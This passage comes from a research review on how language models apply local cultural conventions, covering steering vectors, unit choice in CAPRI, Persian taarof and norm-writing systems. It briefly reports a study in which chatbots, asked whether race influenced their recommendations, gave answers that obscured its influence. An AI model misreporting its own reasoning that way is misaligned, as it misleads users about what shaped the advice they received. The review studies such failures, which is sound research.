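| France | 23.3 | 30.8 | 86.0 |

Steering recovered two-thirds of the gap for Bangladesh but only an eighth for France. Both figures may overstate how well steering works, because they come from the layer and steering strength that worked best for each country.

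The changes were mostly in knowledge of names and places. On the two-option questions, steering raised the share of local answers about cities from 43 to 80 percent. On the CulturalBench questions, which are closer to norms, steering raised the share only from 75 to about 78 percent, while naming the country raised it to 86.

The vectors were not very specific to a country either. The researchers averaged the vectors of all the countries but one and applied the average to the country they had left out. For Russia, this average scored 56.5 percent, slightly better than Russia's own vector. The vectors may therefore work partly by making the model assume the culture associated with the prompt's language.

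In open-ended writing, naming the country made Gemma's responses more similar to each other, and steering did so much less. Averaged over the five languages, the similarity between responses was 0.331 without context, 0.338 with steering and 0.372 with the country named. GPT-4o judged the steered responses less stereotypical than those prompted with the country's name, except in French, and more faithful to the culture, except in Turkish. Several of these differences were within the margin of error, and the researchers didn't ask anyone from the countries concerned to judge the responses.

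A reader from Turkey might have disagreed with GPT-4o about some of them. When Gemma was steered towards Turkey and asked for a traditional dance, it described the dabke, which comes from the Levant, and it gave a Syrian dip as the local dish. For Bangladesh it chose a classical dance from Tamil Nadu in southern India, and for Russia it offered "Ukrainian borscht". A guest who took a steered model's advice could follow a neighbouring country's customs by mistake.

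### Steering when the question already names the place

Steering produced a far smaller gain for one team in the SemEval competition on everyday cultural knowledge. In *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7*, Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen 2.5 72B and came seventh of 17 teams on the multiple-choice questions, with 87.0 percent. Later analysis showed that steering improved the results for some places by at most 1.5 points and lowered them for others, and that the average gain stayed below half a point in every configuration.

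The result is consistent with the earlier one because the vectors were different. Al Ghussin and colleagues made each vector by averaging Qwen's hidden states over 1,000 ordinary sentences in one language and subtracting the average for sentences in other languages. They hoped that steering the model towards Spanish would also bring out its knowledge of Spanish-speaking places. But Mexico, Ecuador and Spain share the Spanish vector, so it can't help the model tell their customs apart.

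The questions in the competition also name the place, as in "What sports do men like to watch the most in Ireland?" In the study by Veselovsky and colleagues, steering helped a model that had not been told the country. Here the question already gives the country, so steering has no missing context to supply, and a model that still answers incorrectly probably lacks the relevant knowledge.

As a check, the team also added random vectors of the same strength, which had almost no effect on average. The language vectors had somewhat larger effects, but they were as likely to hurt as to help. The best layer depended on the task and the prompt. It was the second or third for multiple choice and the seventh or eighth for short answers, whereas the team had chosen layer 26 for its submission.

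### Learning a vector from local norms

Steering can add something new if researchers train the vector on examples instead of computing it from averages. Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues (2026) did this in *YaPO*, using questions about everyday norms and practices in 15 places, many of which share a language. For instance, a model had to distinguish Moroccan from Egyptian customs, or Brazilian from Portuguese ones. Each question came in two versions, one that named the country and one that left the model to infer it from dialect and other hints.

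They trained each vector to make a culturally correct answer more likely and an incorrect one less likely. A hidden state mixes many ideas together, so they first translated it with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the state as a much longer list of features, most of them zero. If Enc and Dec translate into and out of that list, the steered state is

h′ = Dec(ReLU(Enc(h) + λv)) + [h − Dec(Enc(h))].

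ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and λ is the strength. The part in square brackets restores whatever the translation lost.

The table shows average results for Gemma 2 2B on questions that named the country. Another language model graded the written answers from 0 to 10.

| Method | Portuguese: multiple choice (%) | Portuguese: written | Arabic: multiple choice (%) | Arabic: written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
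| No steering | 26.2 | 5.79 | 21.7 | 3.07 |
| Difference of averages | 42.8 | 2.64 | 21.7 | 2.07 |
| Trained vector | 31.2 | 6.15 | 23.9 | 3.21 |
| Trained sparse vector | 44.0 | 5.92 | 24.7 | 3.21 |

These steering results come closest so far to showing a change in norms. The sparse vector raised the Portuguese multiple-choice score by almost 18 points and the Arabic score by 3. When the question didn't name the country, the vector also raised the Portuguese score from 21.9 to 38.2 percent, still below its score when the country was named. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than a point.

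Better multiple-choice scores did not always mean better written answers. A plain difference of averages did nearly as well as the sparse vector on Portuguese multiple choice, but it more than halved the grade for written answers. Someone who looked only at the multiple-choice scores would miss this drop. The sparse vector made a large gain on Portuguese multiple choice but raised the written grade by only 0.13, so much of that gain may reflect skill at the test.

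The researchers also had Gemini write the reference answers, which they then filtered. A higher score therefore means that Gemma agreed more with Gemini's account of Moroccan customs, which may differ from Moroccans' own.

### Steering a model's values

*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) describes an attempt to steer values directly in three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. Small models often refuse survey questions or give bland answers, so the researchers turned the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map into 600 dilemmas. For example, instead of answering a question about the importance of religion, a model had to support or oppose a company's plan to replace religious holidays with days off that employees choose themselves.

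They read the model's leaning from the scores, or logits, that it gave the two options. If z₊ belongs to the secular option and z₋ to the traditional one, the leaning is

P = e^(z₊) / (e^(z₊) + e^(z₋)).

The steering vectors came from pairing each dilemma with its two opposite choices. They changed the models' positions on the map, and combining them with a prompt about the target country brought the models closer to that country's survey results, on average, than either method alone.

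But a vector for one axis also moved the model along the other. Dang and colleagues found that the unintended movement was, on average, 0.72 to 0.81 times as large as the intended movement. When they pushed a model towards secular values, it moved nearly as far along the axis for survival and self-expression. The two axes are also correlated across real countries (r = 0.47), so the models may have learned a genuine pattern. Still, steering can't add one value alone, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to test whether that value improves an answer.

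Steering also reduced the models' general ability. Gemma's accuracy on a multilingual version of MMLU fell from 61 to 53 percent in the worst case, and the other two models lost up to 3 points.

The team asked 65 Vietnamese people both the survey questions and the matching dilemmas. People's survey answers significantly predicted their choices in the dilemmas for only six of the ten values. The sample was small, and some dilemmas may have matched their questions poorly. Even so, knowing someone's values may not be enough to predict what they would do at work or at home.

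Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, tried to allow for disagreement within a country. They used World Values Survey data to build four personas per country: a young, a middle-aged and an older person, and one based on the country as a whole. Their system asks the model the same question under each persona, then moves the model's scores for the possible answers towards the personas' average. It does not change the model's hidden state.

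The more the personas disagree, the less their average can be trusted. If each persona's leaning equals the country's true leaning plus random error with variance τ², the best fraction of the correction to apply with N personas is

γ = Δ² / (Δ² + τ²/N),

where Δ is the true difference between the country's leaning and the model's default. With four personas and an error as large as that difference (τ = Δ), the best fraction is 0.8. Nobody knows Δ in practice, so the system relies on approximations.

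Dao-Sy and colleagues tested it mainly on moral dilemmas about car crashes, comparing the models' preferences with those of people in 20 countries. The gap shrank by 10 to 24 percent for six of the seven models, and by 3 percent for the smallest. By contrast, a paragraph describing the country's average values barely changed the model's preferences.

The system, which used personas drawn from a survey of values, also improved answers on NormAd's etiquette stories and brought models closer to national opinion surveys. It therefore moved moral preferences, norms and survey values in the same direction. The values in the personas may have helped the models judge etiquette. But a persona for a country also indicates which country is meant, and that alone could have been enough for the model to apply the country's norm.

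## Do models apply a local convention they already know?

A model can break a local convention because it doesn't know the convention, or because it knows it but doesn't apply it. Units of measurement are a good way to tell these causes apart, because models know that people in France use Celsius. The choice of unit also doesn't depend on anyone's values, so if local knowledge is ever enough to answer a request properly, it should be enough here.

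### How CAPRI works

*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* introduces CAPRI, a set of 4,992 English conversations between a chatbot and a user from Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the UK or the US. Each conversation concerns an image and ends with a question about it. In 3,672 of them, the user asks for a temperature, distance, speed, room size or price, so the answer needs a unit. The others test words for times and quantities.

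The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write conversations with gaps, then fill the gaps with details typical of each country. In one conversation, a customer gives a name and phone number and wants help with a thermometer that shows both Fahrenheit and Celsius. The customer might be James with an American number or Antoine with a French one, but the rest of the conversation stays the same.

Every conversation has six versions. One contains only the final question, and another replaces both clues with neutral phrases. The next three ask the question after the first clue, after the second clue, and at the conversation's natural end. In the sixth, the user says outright, "I am from France."

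The models had two separate tasks, to name the user's country and to answer the question with a number and a unit. In the second task, the researchers graded only the unit.

### Averaging over possible backgrounds

A model that isn't sure where a user is from should take the different possibilities into account. If X is the conversation, B a possible background and y an answer, then ideally

P(y | X) = Σ_B P(y | X, B) P(B | X).

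P(B | X) is the probability of each background given the conversation, and P(y | X, B) is the probability of the answer for a user with that background.

Here is an example with invented numbers. After Antoine gives his name, the model thinks there is an 80 percent chance that he is French and a 20 percent chance that he is American. It would use Celsius 98 percent of the time for a French user and 5 percent of the time for an American. The probability of Celsius should therefore be

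(0.98 × 0.80) + (0.05 × 0.20) = 0.794.

If Antoine's phone number then raises the chance that he is French to 99 percent, the probability of Celsius should rise to about 97 percent.

A model might identify Antoine as French and have learned that the French use Celsius, but still answer in Fahrenheit because it fails to combine the two facts. CAPRI can detect this failure because it tests country identification and unit choice separately.

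### Knowing the country and using the wrong unit

Without clues, the models almost never named the right country, and they chose the right unit about 30 to 60 percent of the time. With one clue, they named the right country around 80 percent of the time, and with two, almost always. Their accuracy on units rose much more slowly and stayed well below their accuracy on countries. The gap narrowed when users stated their country, except for Llama 3.2, which still often used the wrong unit.

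When given no clues, the models did worse than a program that always answered in metric units and dollars. Such a program would be right about 74 percent of the time, because eight of the ten countries use metric units for everything in the test.

The models also had a hint that real users seldom give. Their prompt included an instruction to customise the answer to the user's "preference and cultural background", but no instruction to work out what that background was.

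Unit scores improved when the models reasoned before answering, and improved more when the prompt told them to infer the user's background first. With that instruction, the best model in each family chose the right unit at least as often as it had named the right country, but smaller models still got the country right more often than the unit. In a rough keyword search of the models' reasoning, the largest Gemma model explicitly linked the user's country to the unit in 93 percent of cases, and the smallest in 3 percent.

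The extra instruction contained no facts about France and no values, so the models must already have known the convention and failed to apply it. Once they applied it, they chose Celsius without needing an account of French values. This supports the weak reading of the sufficiency claim, at least for conventions. However, the models were fairly small or cheap, and the only commercial one was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Stronger models that reason by default may have less trouble.

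People make the same mistake. The researchers asked people who had lived in each country for at least five of the past 15 years to play the chatbot. These participants chose the right unit 91.2 percent of the time for users from that country, but only 75.0 percent of the time when the user was an American included as a check. The second figure is a better measure of adapting to the user, since someone used to Korean units could do well on the Korean conversations by answering out of habit. Both figures are probably too high, because the researchers excluded people who got most answers wrong.

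### What models assume without clues

When the models were given only the final question, they most often answered that they didn't know the user's country. When they did guess, they usually chose the United States, and Qwen 32B did so 94 percent of the time. Yet they preferred metric units, which don't fit an American user, so their guesses about the country evidently had little influence on their choice of unit.

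Prices were an exception, as Gemini gave every price in dollars. The researchers suggest this is because dollars appear so often in English text. In a large collection of web pages, they found "USD" 113 million times and the test's other currencies 58 million times combined.

A small test in other languages gave a similar result. The researchers translated the conversations about prices into Korean, French and Portuguese and gave them to Qwen 32B. The language alone made it easy to identify the country, but the model still used dollars 29 percent of the time when there were no other clues and 5 percent when there were two. This resembles the pumpkin example, where GPT-4o gave the Japanese answer only when the question mentioned Japan.

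### Getting the number right

CAPRI doesn't check the number, so it could count a chair's price as correct because it is in won, even if the amount is wrong by a factor of ten. In *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*, Bui, Park and colleagues (2025) tested the numbers by asking seven open models for national income per person, food prices and distances between cities.

When the models could choose the unit, they usually followed local practice. They always used kilometres for cities in Germany, Russia, China and Japan, and used miles for American cities 73 percent of the time. For national income, they mostly used dollars.

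The models' answers were often less accurate when the prompt required a different unit. The score was 100 minus the average percentage error, with each error capped at 100. For countries that sell food by the kilogram, Llama 3.3 70B scored 57 on prices per kilogram but 29 on prices per pound, although converting one to the other takes a single multiplication. Step-by-step reasoning fixed most of these errors in the largest models, but the longer answers could cost up to 300 percent more. These models are now old, but their problem resembles the one in CAPRI. They often failed to combine what they knew unless they worked through the steps.

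### What counts as "morning" or "few"

The choice of unit affects how a model expresses its answer more than how it understands the request. Words for times and quantities can affect both. If someone asks for a reminder "in the evening", the assistant has to know which hours the user would call evening. Earlier research found that these hours differ between countries.

The remaining 1,320 conversations in CAPRI cover this kind of difference. The model has to label the time shown on a clock as morning, noon, afternoon, evening or night, or describe a group of objects as few, some, half, most or almost all. These questions have no correct answers, so the researchers measured how often a model's answer changed with the user's country.

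Answers differed more between countries as clues accumulated, but the effect was small. In the largest Qwen, Gemma and Gemini models, replacing the neutral phrases with national clues changed 5.6 to 8.5 percent of answers on average.

Many of the changes don't look like cultural adaptation. On a series of ten clocks, a single clue moved one of Gemini's answers from "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries. French and Japanese clues should not have the same effect if the model is following local usage. Gemini also described a basket of eggs as "some". Its answer changed to "half" when the user was called Lucas and mentioned samba, but back to "some" when the user simply said he was from Brazil.

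The researchers didn't ask people from these countries the same questions, so we can't tell whether any of the changes were right. The models also had to choose a word, whereas an assistant setting a reminder has to interpret the user's word. The results are therefore little evidence of whether local usage would help a model understand a request.

### Indirect requests in Korean

Local norms can also determine whether a remark is a request at all. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Room, Read the Image*, tested this with 57 Korean and 45 English items. Each one shows a scene and quotes a remark by someone in it, and the model chooses between four interpretations. The researchers divided the remarks into three levels of indirectness. The table gives an example of each level and the average accuracy of the eight models:

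| Level | Example | English (%) | Korean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional request | "Can you open the window?" | 80 | 77 |
| Strong hint | "I wish we had some fresh air." | 85 | 58 |
| Mild hint | "The air feels stuffy." | 45 | 50 |

The overall gap between English and Korean was much larger for small models. Gemini 3 scored 93 percent in English and 88 in Korean, while Qwen3 8B scored 76 and 52. Gemini's five-point gap amounts to about three Korean items.

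Kim and colleagues found that models often understood the words and the scene but mistook Korean requests for plain statements. They attribute some of these errors to Korean food culture, collectivist norms, generational differences, and words that imitate sounds. The researchers didn't ask the models about these norms directly, so the errors could be another failure to use known norms, or the models may not have known them.

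The comparison between languages is also imperfect because the Korean and English items use different scenes, and the English ones are adapted from published research that the models may have seen in training. Mild hints were just as hard in English, so much of the difficulty seems to lie in understanding hints in general.

Kim and colleagues' results only weakly support their conclusion that Korean training helps most with less direct requests. The Korean commercial model HyperCLOVA scored 81 percent on strong hints in Korean, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 averaged 86 percent. On mild hints, HyperCLOVA scored 76 percent and the other two averaged 75 percent.

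The models also needed the images less than the researchers intended. With the images swapped at random, GPT-5.2's Korean score fell from 78 to 65 percent and Gemini's from 88 to 81. Both could still answer most questions correctly from the remark and the options.

### Translating an email for a Japanese supervisor

A few lines of context can be enough to make a model use norms it otherwise neglects. In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025) had GPT-4.5 translate five workplace emails from English into Japanese. In each, an American employee wrote to a supervisor to make a request, refuse an invitation, disagree, apologise or say thank you.

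The researchers used three prompts. In the plain one, they only asked for a translation. In the second, they said the email was from an American to a Japanese supervisor and asked for a respectful tone that followed Japanese norms. In the third, they also listed the norms, such as using the supervisor's surname and job title, opening with a set phrase and avoiding direct refusals.

With the plain prompt, GPT-4.5 kept the American first names and added a Japanese honorific. It switched to surnames when the prompt described the recipient. When the prompt spelled out the norms, it sometimes added job titles, and in the email asking for more time it added an admission of the sender's "failure to check properly".

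Fifty native Japanese speakers then rated all 15 translations on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Prompt | Appropriateness | Willingness to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.52 | 5.41 |
| Recipient described | 5.72 | 5.55 |
| Norms stated | 5.83 | 5.64 |

Describing the recipient produced about two-thirds of the total gain in appropriateness. The further gain from stating the norms was not statistically significant, so GPT-4.5 may already have had most of the information in the longest prompt. Willingness to comply improved significantly only between the plain prompt and the longest prompt. All the gains were modest, since readers already found the plain translations fairly appropriate.

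The study can't show that naming the audience was enough, since the second prompt also told GPT-4.5 to act as a translator who knew Japanese business etiquette. It also doesn't separate norms from values, because the third prompt both described Japan as hierarchical and collectivist and explained that people are often indirect to preserve harmony.

### The risk of guessing wrong

Even a correct guess about a user's background can lead a model to the wrong answer, so having models infer that background and adapt to it is an imperfect remedy if they often know a convention but fail to apply it. If Antoine has moved from Lyon to Ohio, he is still French, but his oven probably uses Fahrenheit. A postcode or local phone number is better evidence of which units he needs than his name is. CAPRI uses both kinds of clue and treats the user's country of origin as deciding the answer.

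Some clues also invite stereotypes. One CAPRI conversation uses basketball to suggest an American and table tennis to suggest a Chinese user, but people play both sports all over the world. *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that models make assumptions about users' cultures based on their names, and stereotype some cultures more than others.

These assumptions can influence important decisions. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) asked seven chatbots to recommend American universities and neighbourhoods. When a user mentioned something the chatbots associated with a racial group, the chatbots recommended places where more people from that group lived or studied, even though the user hadn't stated a race or asked them to consider it. When the researchers asked whether race had influenced the recommendations,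 the chatbots' answers tended to obscure its influence.

A model can guess wrong about who a user is even after the user has told it. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested three small models in simulated conversations. In one example, a user introduced himself as a man and then talked about hobbies stereotypically associated with women, such as designing clothes, and the model came to treat him as a woman. The study covered age, gender, race and social class, so it doesn't show how often models would make the same mistake about nationality.

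Stating a user's identity explicitly can also bias answers that identity shouldn't affect. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) conveyed users' age, gender or race in six ways, including names, direct statements and earlier conversations, and collected more than ten million responses from seven models. Some questions asked whether the user should see a doctor, and doctors had confirmed that the right answer didn't depend on who was asking. More explicit cues generally led to greater differences between groups.

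In CAPRI, explicitly stating the user's country helped most models choose the right unit. A model therefore has to determine both what a user's background is and whether it matters to the request. Local customs aren't enough to determine whether it matters, because a list of French conventions doesn't cover when being French is irrelevant.

The averaging formula also leaves out how much harm a mistake would do. An 80 percent chance that Antoine is French is enough to justify answering in Celsius, since the model can easily add Fahrenheit, but it is a poor reason to assume that he drinks wine. A wrong guess could cause real offence when custom determines whether an offer is sincere, as in Persian ritual politeness. In such cases, the model would do better to state its assumption or ask where the user is.

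## Does supplying the local norm improve responses to requests and offers?

A wrong unit is usually easy to notice and correct. Custom matters more when it changes what someone's words mean, because a model that takes them literally can misunderstand the whole exchange. The best-studied example is Persian etiquette, where researchers have measured how well models do without help and how much they improve with examples and training. NormCraft, a newer system, tests more directly whether adding a norm improves the response. It writes out the relevant norm and gives it to an otherwise unchanged model.

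### "Be my guest this time"

Taarof is a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people often say something other than what they mean. A host keeps offering food after the guest has refused it, and someone who is complimented plays it down. A taxi driver in Iran might end a ride by saying, "Be my guest this time." A passenger who thanks him and gets out has made a mistake, because he expects her to insist on paying and, after a few polite rounds, to pay.

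*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models know this. Its benchmark, TaarofBench, has 450 short role-plays. Each gives a place, two roles, some background and an opening line, and the model has to reply in character. In about 70 percent of them, taarof is expected. For example, an employee whose boss offers coffee should decline at first. In the rest, taarof would be out of place. If an employee brings a traditional tea to a meeting, the CEO should try some, because refusing could seem disrespectful.

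The team based the scenarios on academic and cultural references, had GPT-4 write variations, and asked five native speakers to review them all. GPT-4 also graded the replies by comparing each one with a description of the expected behaviour. It agreed with human graders on 94 percent of a sample of 50.

Thirty-three people answered 30 of the scenarios. A third were native Persian speakers, a third were heritage speakers, who grew up around the language without being fully immersed in it, and a third were not Iranian. The five models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on Persian text.

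| Group | Taarof expected (%) | Taarof out of place (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 81.8 | 90.9 |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0 | 87.3 |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3 | 81.8 |
| Models | 34–42 | 76–93 |

The models did about as well as people with no Iranian background. Their high scores in the right-hand column don't show much knowledge of Iran, since someone who takes every offer at face value will usually get those scenarios right.

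Polite replies often didn't meet the Persian expectation. An automatic classifier rated 84.5 percent of Llama's replies as at least somewhat polite, but only 41.7 percent met the expectation. When a co-worker offered to share lunch, one model thanked him warmly and asked what he had, which is polite in many places but skips the initial refusal that Persian etiquette calls for.

Dorna scored 40.7 percent, slightly below the general model it was made from. Like the Indian models that kept their base models' behavior, it had learned more of the language but not this custom.

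Native speakers also departed from the expected behaviour almost a fifth of the time. In an interview for IBM's *New research reveals AI’s cultural blindspots*, Gohari Sadr said that taarof has no exact rules and varies between regions and generations. Telling wedding guests to bring as many people as they want is common in smaller cities but unusual in Tehran. The benchmark includes only forms of taarof that most people agree on, so taarof varies more in everyday life than in the benchmark.

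### Acting on the norm and explaining it

Gohari Sadr also told IBM that the models can define taarof and list ten examples of it when asked. They fail when they have to use it in a scene, much as the models in CAPRI could state that France uses Celsius but answered in Fahrenheit.

The role-plays also differ from an ordinary request. A traveller might ask an assistant, "The driver says the ride is free. Should I still pay?" That question clearly points to taarof, so a model that fails the role-play might still answer it well. TaarofBench is a better guide to how a model behaves when it translates a conversation, drafts a reply or negotiates for someone without being asked about etiquette.

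Each role-play also ends after one reply, whereas real taarof takes several turns. A driver who is the passenger's cousin may truly not want the money, and the passenger finds out by insisting on paying and seeing how he responds. The benchmark can't show whether a model would recognize a sincere offer after the second or third round.

Branco and colleagues object that politeness rituals are too narrow to represent cultural alignment in general. This is a good reason not to treat the score as a measure of how well a model understands Iran. But the narrow focus is useful for testing whether local norms are enough to understand a request, because it is fairly clear which norm the model needs.

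### Persian helped more than naming Iran

When the researchers translated the scenarios into Persian, all five models did better on those that called for taarof. DeepSeek's score rose from 36.6 to 68.6 percent. GPT-4o gained 33 points and Claude 25, while Llama gained 13 and Dorna 11. The Persian scenarios did not explain the custom, so the larger models must have had much of the relevant knowledge already.

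The English scenarios normally named Iran as the setting. Removing this detail barely changed the scores of GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek, but it lowered Llama's by 11.7 points and Dorna's by 4.5.

This is the reverse of the pumpkin example, where naming the country helped. That may be because the colour of a pumpkin is a fact about a place, while taarof is partly a way of speaking. Persian has set phrases for declining an offer, and a model writing in Persian is more likely to produce them. If so, a model can have learned a norm but apply it in one language and not another. Gohari Sadr pointed out in the interview that this is inconvenient for foreigners who want to learn the custom, since most of them will ask in English.

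GPT-4's grading may have affected the size of the gain. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) examined how models decline harmful requests and found that Persian refusals were often indirect. An automatic judge missed them unless they came at the start of the response. If GPT-4 missed some correct refusals in the same way when it graded taarof, the true gain from Persian would be even larger.

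### Following the custom for the wrong reason

A model can give the expected reply without applying the norm behind it. When a woman offered a co-worker some of her lunch, GPT-4o declined, as taarof requires, but its explanation was that sharing food would be inappropriate in Iran, "especially given our genders". In another scene, it insisted on paying for dinner and gave as its reason that men are supposed to pay.

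Gohari Sadr and colleagues say that the custom in these scenes is the same for men and women. Yet in 110 pairs of scenarios that differed only in gender, GPT-4o met the expectation 43.6 percent of the time with women and 30.9 percent with men. Some Iranians may use more taarof with women, but the models' explanations suggest that stereotypes produced some of the correct answers.

### Teaching a model taarof

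The researchers then tried to improve Llama 3 8B. They set aside 105 scenarios for testing and kept variations of the same scene together so that the model wouldn't train on near-copies of test questions. The unchanged model scored 37.2 percent on the test scenarios that called for taarof.

Putting 12 worked examples in the prompt, one for each topic (such as gifts or compliments), raised the score to 57.6 percent. Supervised fine-tuning on good replies raised it to 59.0 percent. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two replies, raised it to 79.5 percent, more than double the original score. Gohari Sadr and colleagues describe the two fine-tuning gains as 21.8 and 42.3 percent, but these are percentage points.

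The model's score also rose on scenarios where taarof was out of place, from 63.0 percent to 77.8 percent with supervised fine-tuning and 70.4 percent with preference optimization. If it had simply learned to refuse everything, this score would have fallen. The gains are only four and two scenarios out of 27, so they mainly show that training did no obvious harm. In the IBM interview, co-author Karine Megerdoomian said that the models had got a little better at recognizing when taarof was not appropriate, and that knowing when it is appropriate was the harder challenge. The published scores, however, improved more on scenarios where taarof was appropriate.

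Some of the improved replies suggest that the model had learned what people say more than when it makes sense to say it. In one example, a friend at a cinema offers to buy the popcorn, and the trained model insists on paying because the friend is "a guest in our home". GPT-4 accepted the reply because insisting on paying was the expected behaviour, but an Iranian friend would be puzzled to be called a guest in someone's home while at a cinema.

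The 12 examples may have helped by bringing out knowledge Llama already had, as the team suggests, or by teaching it to decline first. Either way, a few examples of one custom made a large difference without any general account of Iranian values. The example replies displayed modesty and deference, though, so they may have conveyed some values along with the norm. The team didn't test the simplest remedy, stating the rule in the prompt.

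### Later Persian tests

All five models date from 2024, and nobody seems to have published results for current ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, still uses the original TaarofBench result as its example of models defaulting to Western directness. Newer models may do much better, especially if they reason before answering.

A later Persian benchmark covers taarof among 81 customs and superstitions, but only for models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. In *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026), seven such models averaged 76.7 percent on factual questions and 55.4 percent on questions about situations. One situation question asks why a mother won't let her feverish son eat melon, which traditional Persian medicine classes as a "cold" food. The factual questions also cover history and geography,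 so the gap doesn't come only from failing to apply known customs.

The benchmark also pairs each custom with a violation of it. Most models accepted both, for example standing up when elders arrive and staying seated for comfort.

Persian training made Llama 3.1 8B worse at rejecting violations. The original model rejected 73 percent of them, while its Persian-adapted version, Dorna2, rejected only 30 percent. But Dorna2 also accepted more of the correct behaviour, 91 percent compared with 63. Averaging the two scores gives 68 percent for Llama and about 60 for Dorna2, so most of the change was that Dorna2 accepted more behaviour, whether correct or not. Kim and colleagues similarly found that the Korean model HyperCLOVA rarely recovered the meaning of indirect requests when other models had missed the cultural context. These results weaken the case that more text in the local language will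 supply the missing norms by itself.

### Writing the norm down first

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NORMCRAFT*, split the job between two models. When a request comes in, the following happens:

1. A norm writer, Qwen3.5 9B, reads the request and writes up to three statements about the customs that apply. Its instructions forbid it to answer the request.
2. A second model, usually Qwen3.5 4B, receives the request and the statements, with a warning that they may be incomplete or wrong. It then writes the answer.

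Only the writer is trained. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned 610 norms from 124 countries and regions into 1,290 short scenes. In some, a person is about to act, and in others the person has already followed or broken the norm. The writer has to recover the norm in every case, which should keep it from assuming that whatever people do in a scene is the norm.

The main test was SafeWorld, a set of questions that each come with a reference norm. Zhang and colleagues used 483 of them. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, listed the norms that each answer put forward and checked which ones matched the reference. If answer i contains nᵢ norms, of which mᵢ match, the two scores over N answers are

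Coverage = (number of answers with mᵢ > 0) / N

Faithfulness = (1/N) Σ mᵢ / max(nᵢ, 1).

Suppose an answer about a trip gives advice on dress, greetings, tipping and photography, and only the advice on dress matches the reference. The answer counts fully towards coverage, but its faithfulness is 0.25.

The table gives the results for Qwen3.5 4B. CultureBank is a second test, with 1,885 questions based on customs that people described on TikTok and Reddit.

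| What the answering model had | SafeWorld coverage (%) | SafeWorld faithfulness (%) | CultureBank coverage (%) | CultureBank faithfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 52.4 | 31.7 | 81.3 | 17.2 |
| Its own reasoning | 57.6 | 37.7 | 77.1 | 19.7 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 58.8 | 39.1 | 78.7 | 34.9 |
| Norms found by keyword search | 50.9 | 30.8 | 45.3 | 13.5 |
| Norms found by similar meaning | 49.1 | 27.8 | 50.1 | 15.4 |
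| Norms from an untrained writer | 72.7 | 43.4 | 67.7 | 18.6 |
| The same, with three examples | 74.1 | 49.3 | 74.9 | 23.7 |
| Norms from the trained writer | 76.8 | 53.2 | 81.6 | 28.1 |

### Where the SafeWorld gain came from

On SafeWorld, the trained writer raised coverage by 24 points and an untrained writer raised it by 20. Most of the gain therefore came from having a model write out the norm rather than from the training.

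The model writing the norms didn't need to be larger than the model answering, either. When an untrained Qwen3.5 4B wrote the norms for another copy of itself, coverage was 75.4 percent. The model could evidently state many norms that it left out of its direct answers.

However, for 407 of the 483 questions, the writer's instructions were to identify the norms that the behaviour in the question violated, which revealed that something was wrong. The answering model got no such hint when it worked alone or reasoned first, which may be why its own reasoning added only five points. A fairer comparison would give the answering model the same hint.

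In the retrieval condition, the system searched the writer's training material and gave the answering model the three closest statements. That material has only about five norms per country, so the closest match could easily concern another place or custom. Coverage fell slightly on SafeWorld and by more than 30 points on CultureBank. Evidently, a true norm that doesn't apply can be worse than none, and so can a false one.

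Larger models gained less. With the trained writer's help, coverage rose by 36.4 points for a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters and by 13.5 points for one with 27 billion, which already reached 65.4 percent without help. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a frontier model in the answering role, where the gain could be smaller still. They did test some as writers, and Claude Opus 5.5 raised the 0.8-billion-parameter model's coverage to 84.3 percent.

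### Why CultureBank looks different

On CultureBank, the trained writer raised coverage by only 0.3 points. Direct answers already mentioned a matching custom 81.3 percent of the time, perhaps because the CultureBank questions are more explicit requests for cultural advice.

Answer length probably matters as well. Answers on CultureBank could be six times as long as those on SafeWorld, where the prompt asked for four to eight sentences. A long answer can list many customs, and only one has to match. The direct answers had a faithfulness of only 17.2 percent, which fits this explanation. The trained writer raised faithfulness to 28.1 percent, so a larger share of the customs in its answers matched the reference.

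The untrained writer lowered coverage to 67.7 percent, but the scoring exaggerates the drop because a CultureBank answer scored zero whenever a writer's output was unusable. On SafeWorld, the system fell back on a direct answer in those cases.

### A check by human raters

Two people graded the answers to 50 SafeWorld questions without knowing which system had produced them. They found a matching norm in 51 percent of direct answers, 73 percent of those that used the trained writer, and 75 percent of those that used the untrained writer with three examples. These ratings confirm that written norms end up in the answers. The two-point difference between the writers is well within the margin of error, so the ratings don't show that training the writer works better than giving it three examples.

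They were also counting norms, as GPT-5.6 Luna had done. They didn't say which answer they would rather have received.

### Mentioning a norm and serving the request

Zhang and colleagues illustrate their system with a request for sunscreen advice. The direct answer covers sunscreen. With the norm supplied, the answer also recommends suitable clothing, which the researchers present as an improvement.

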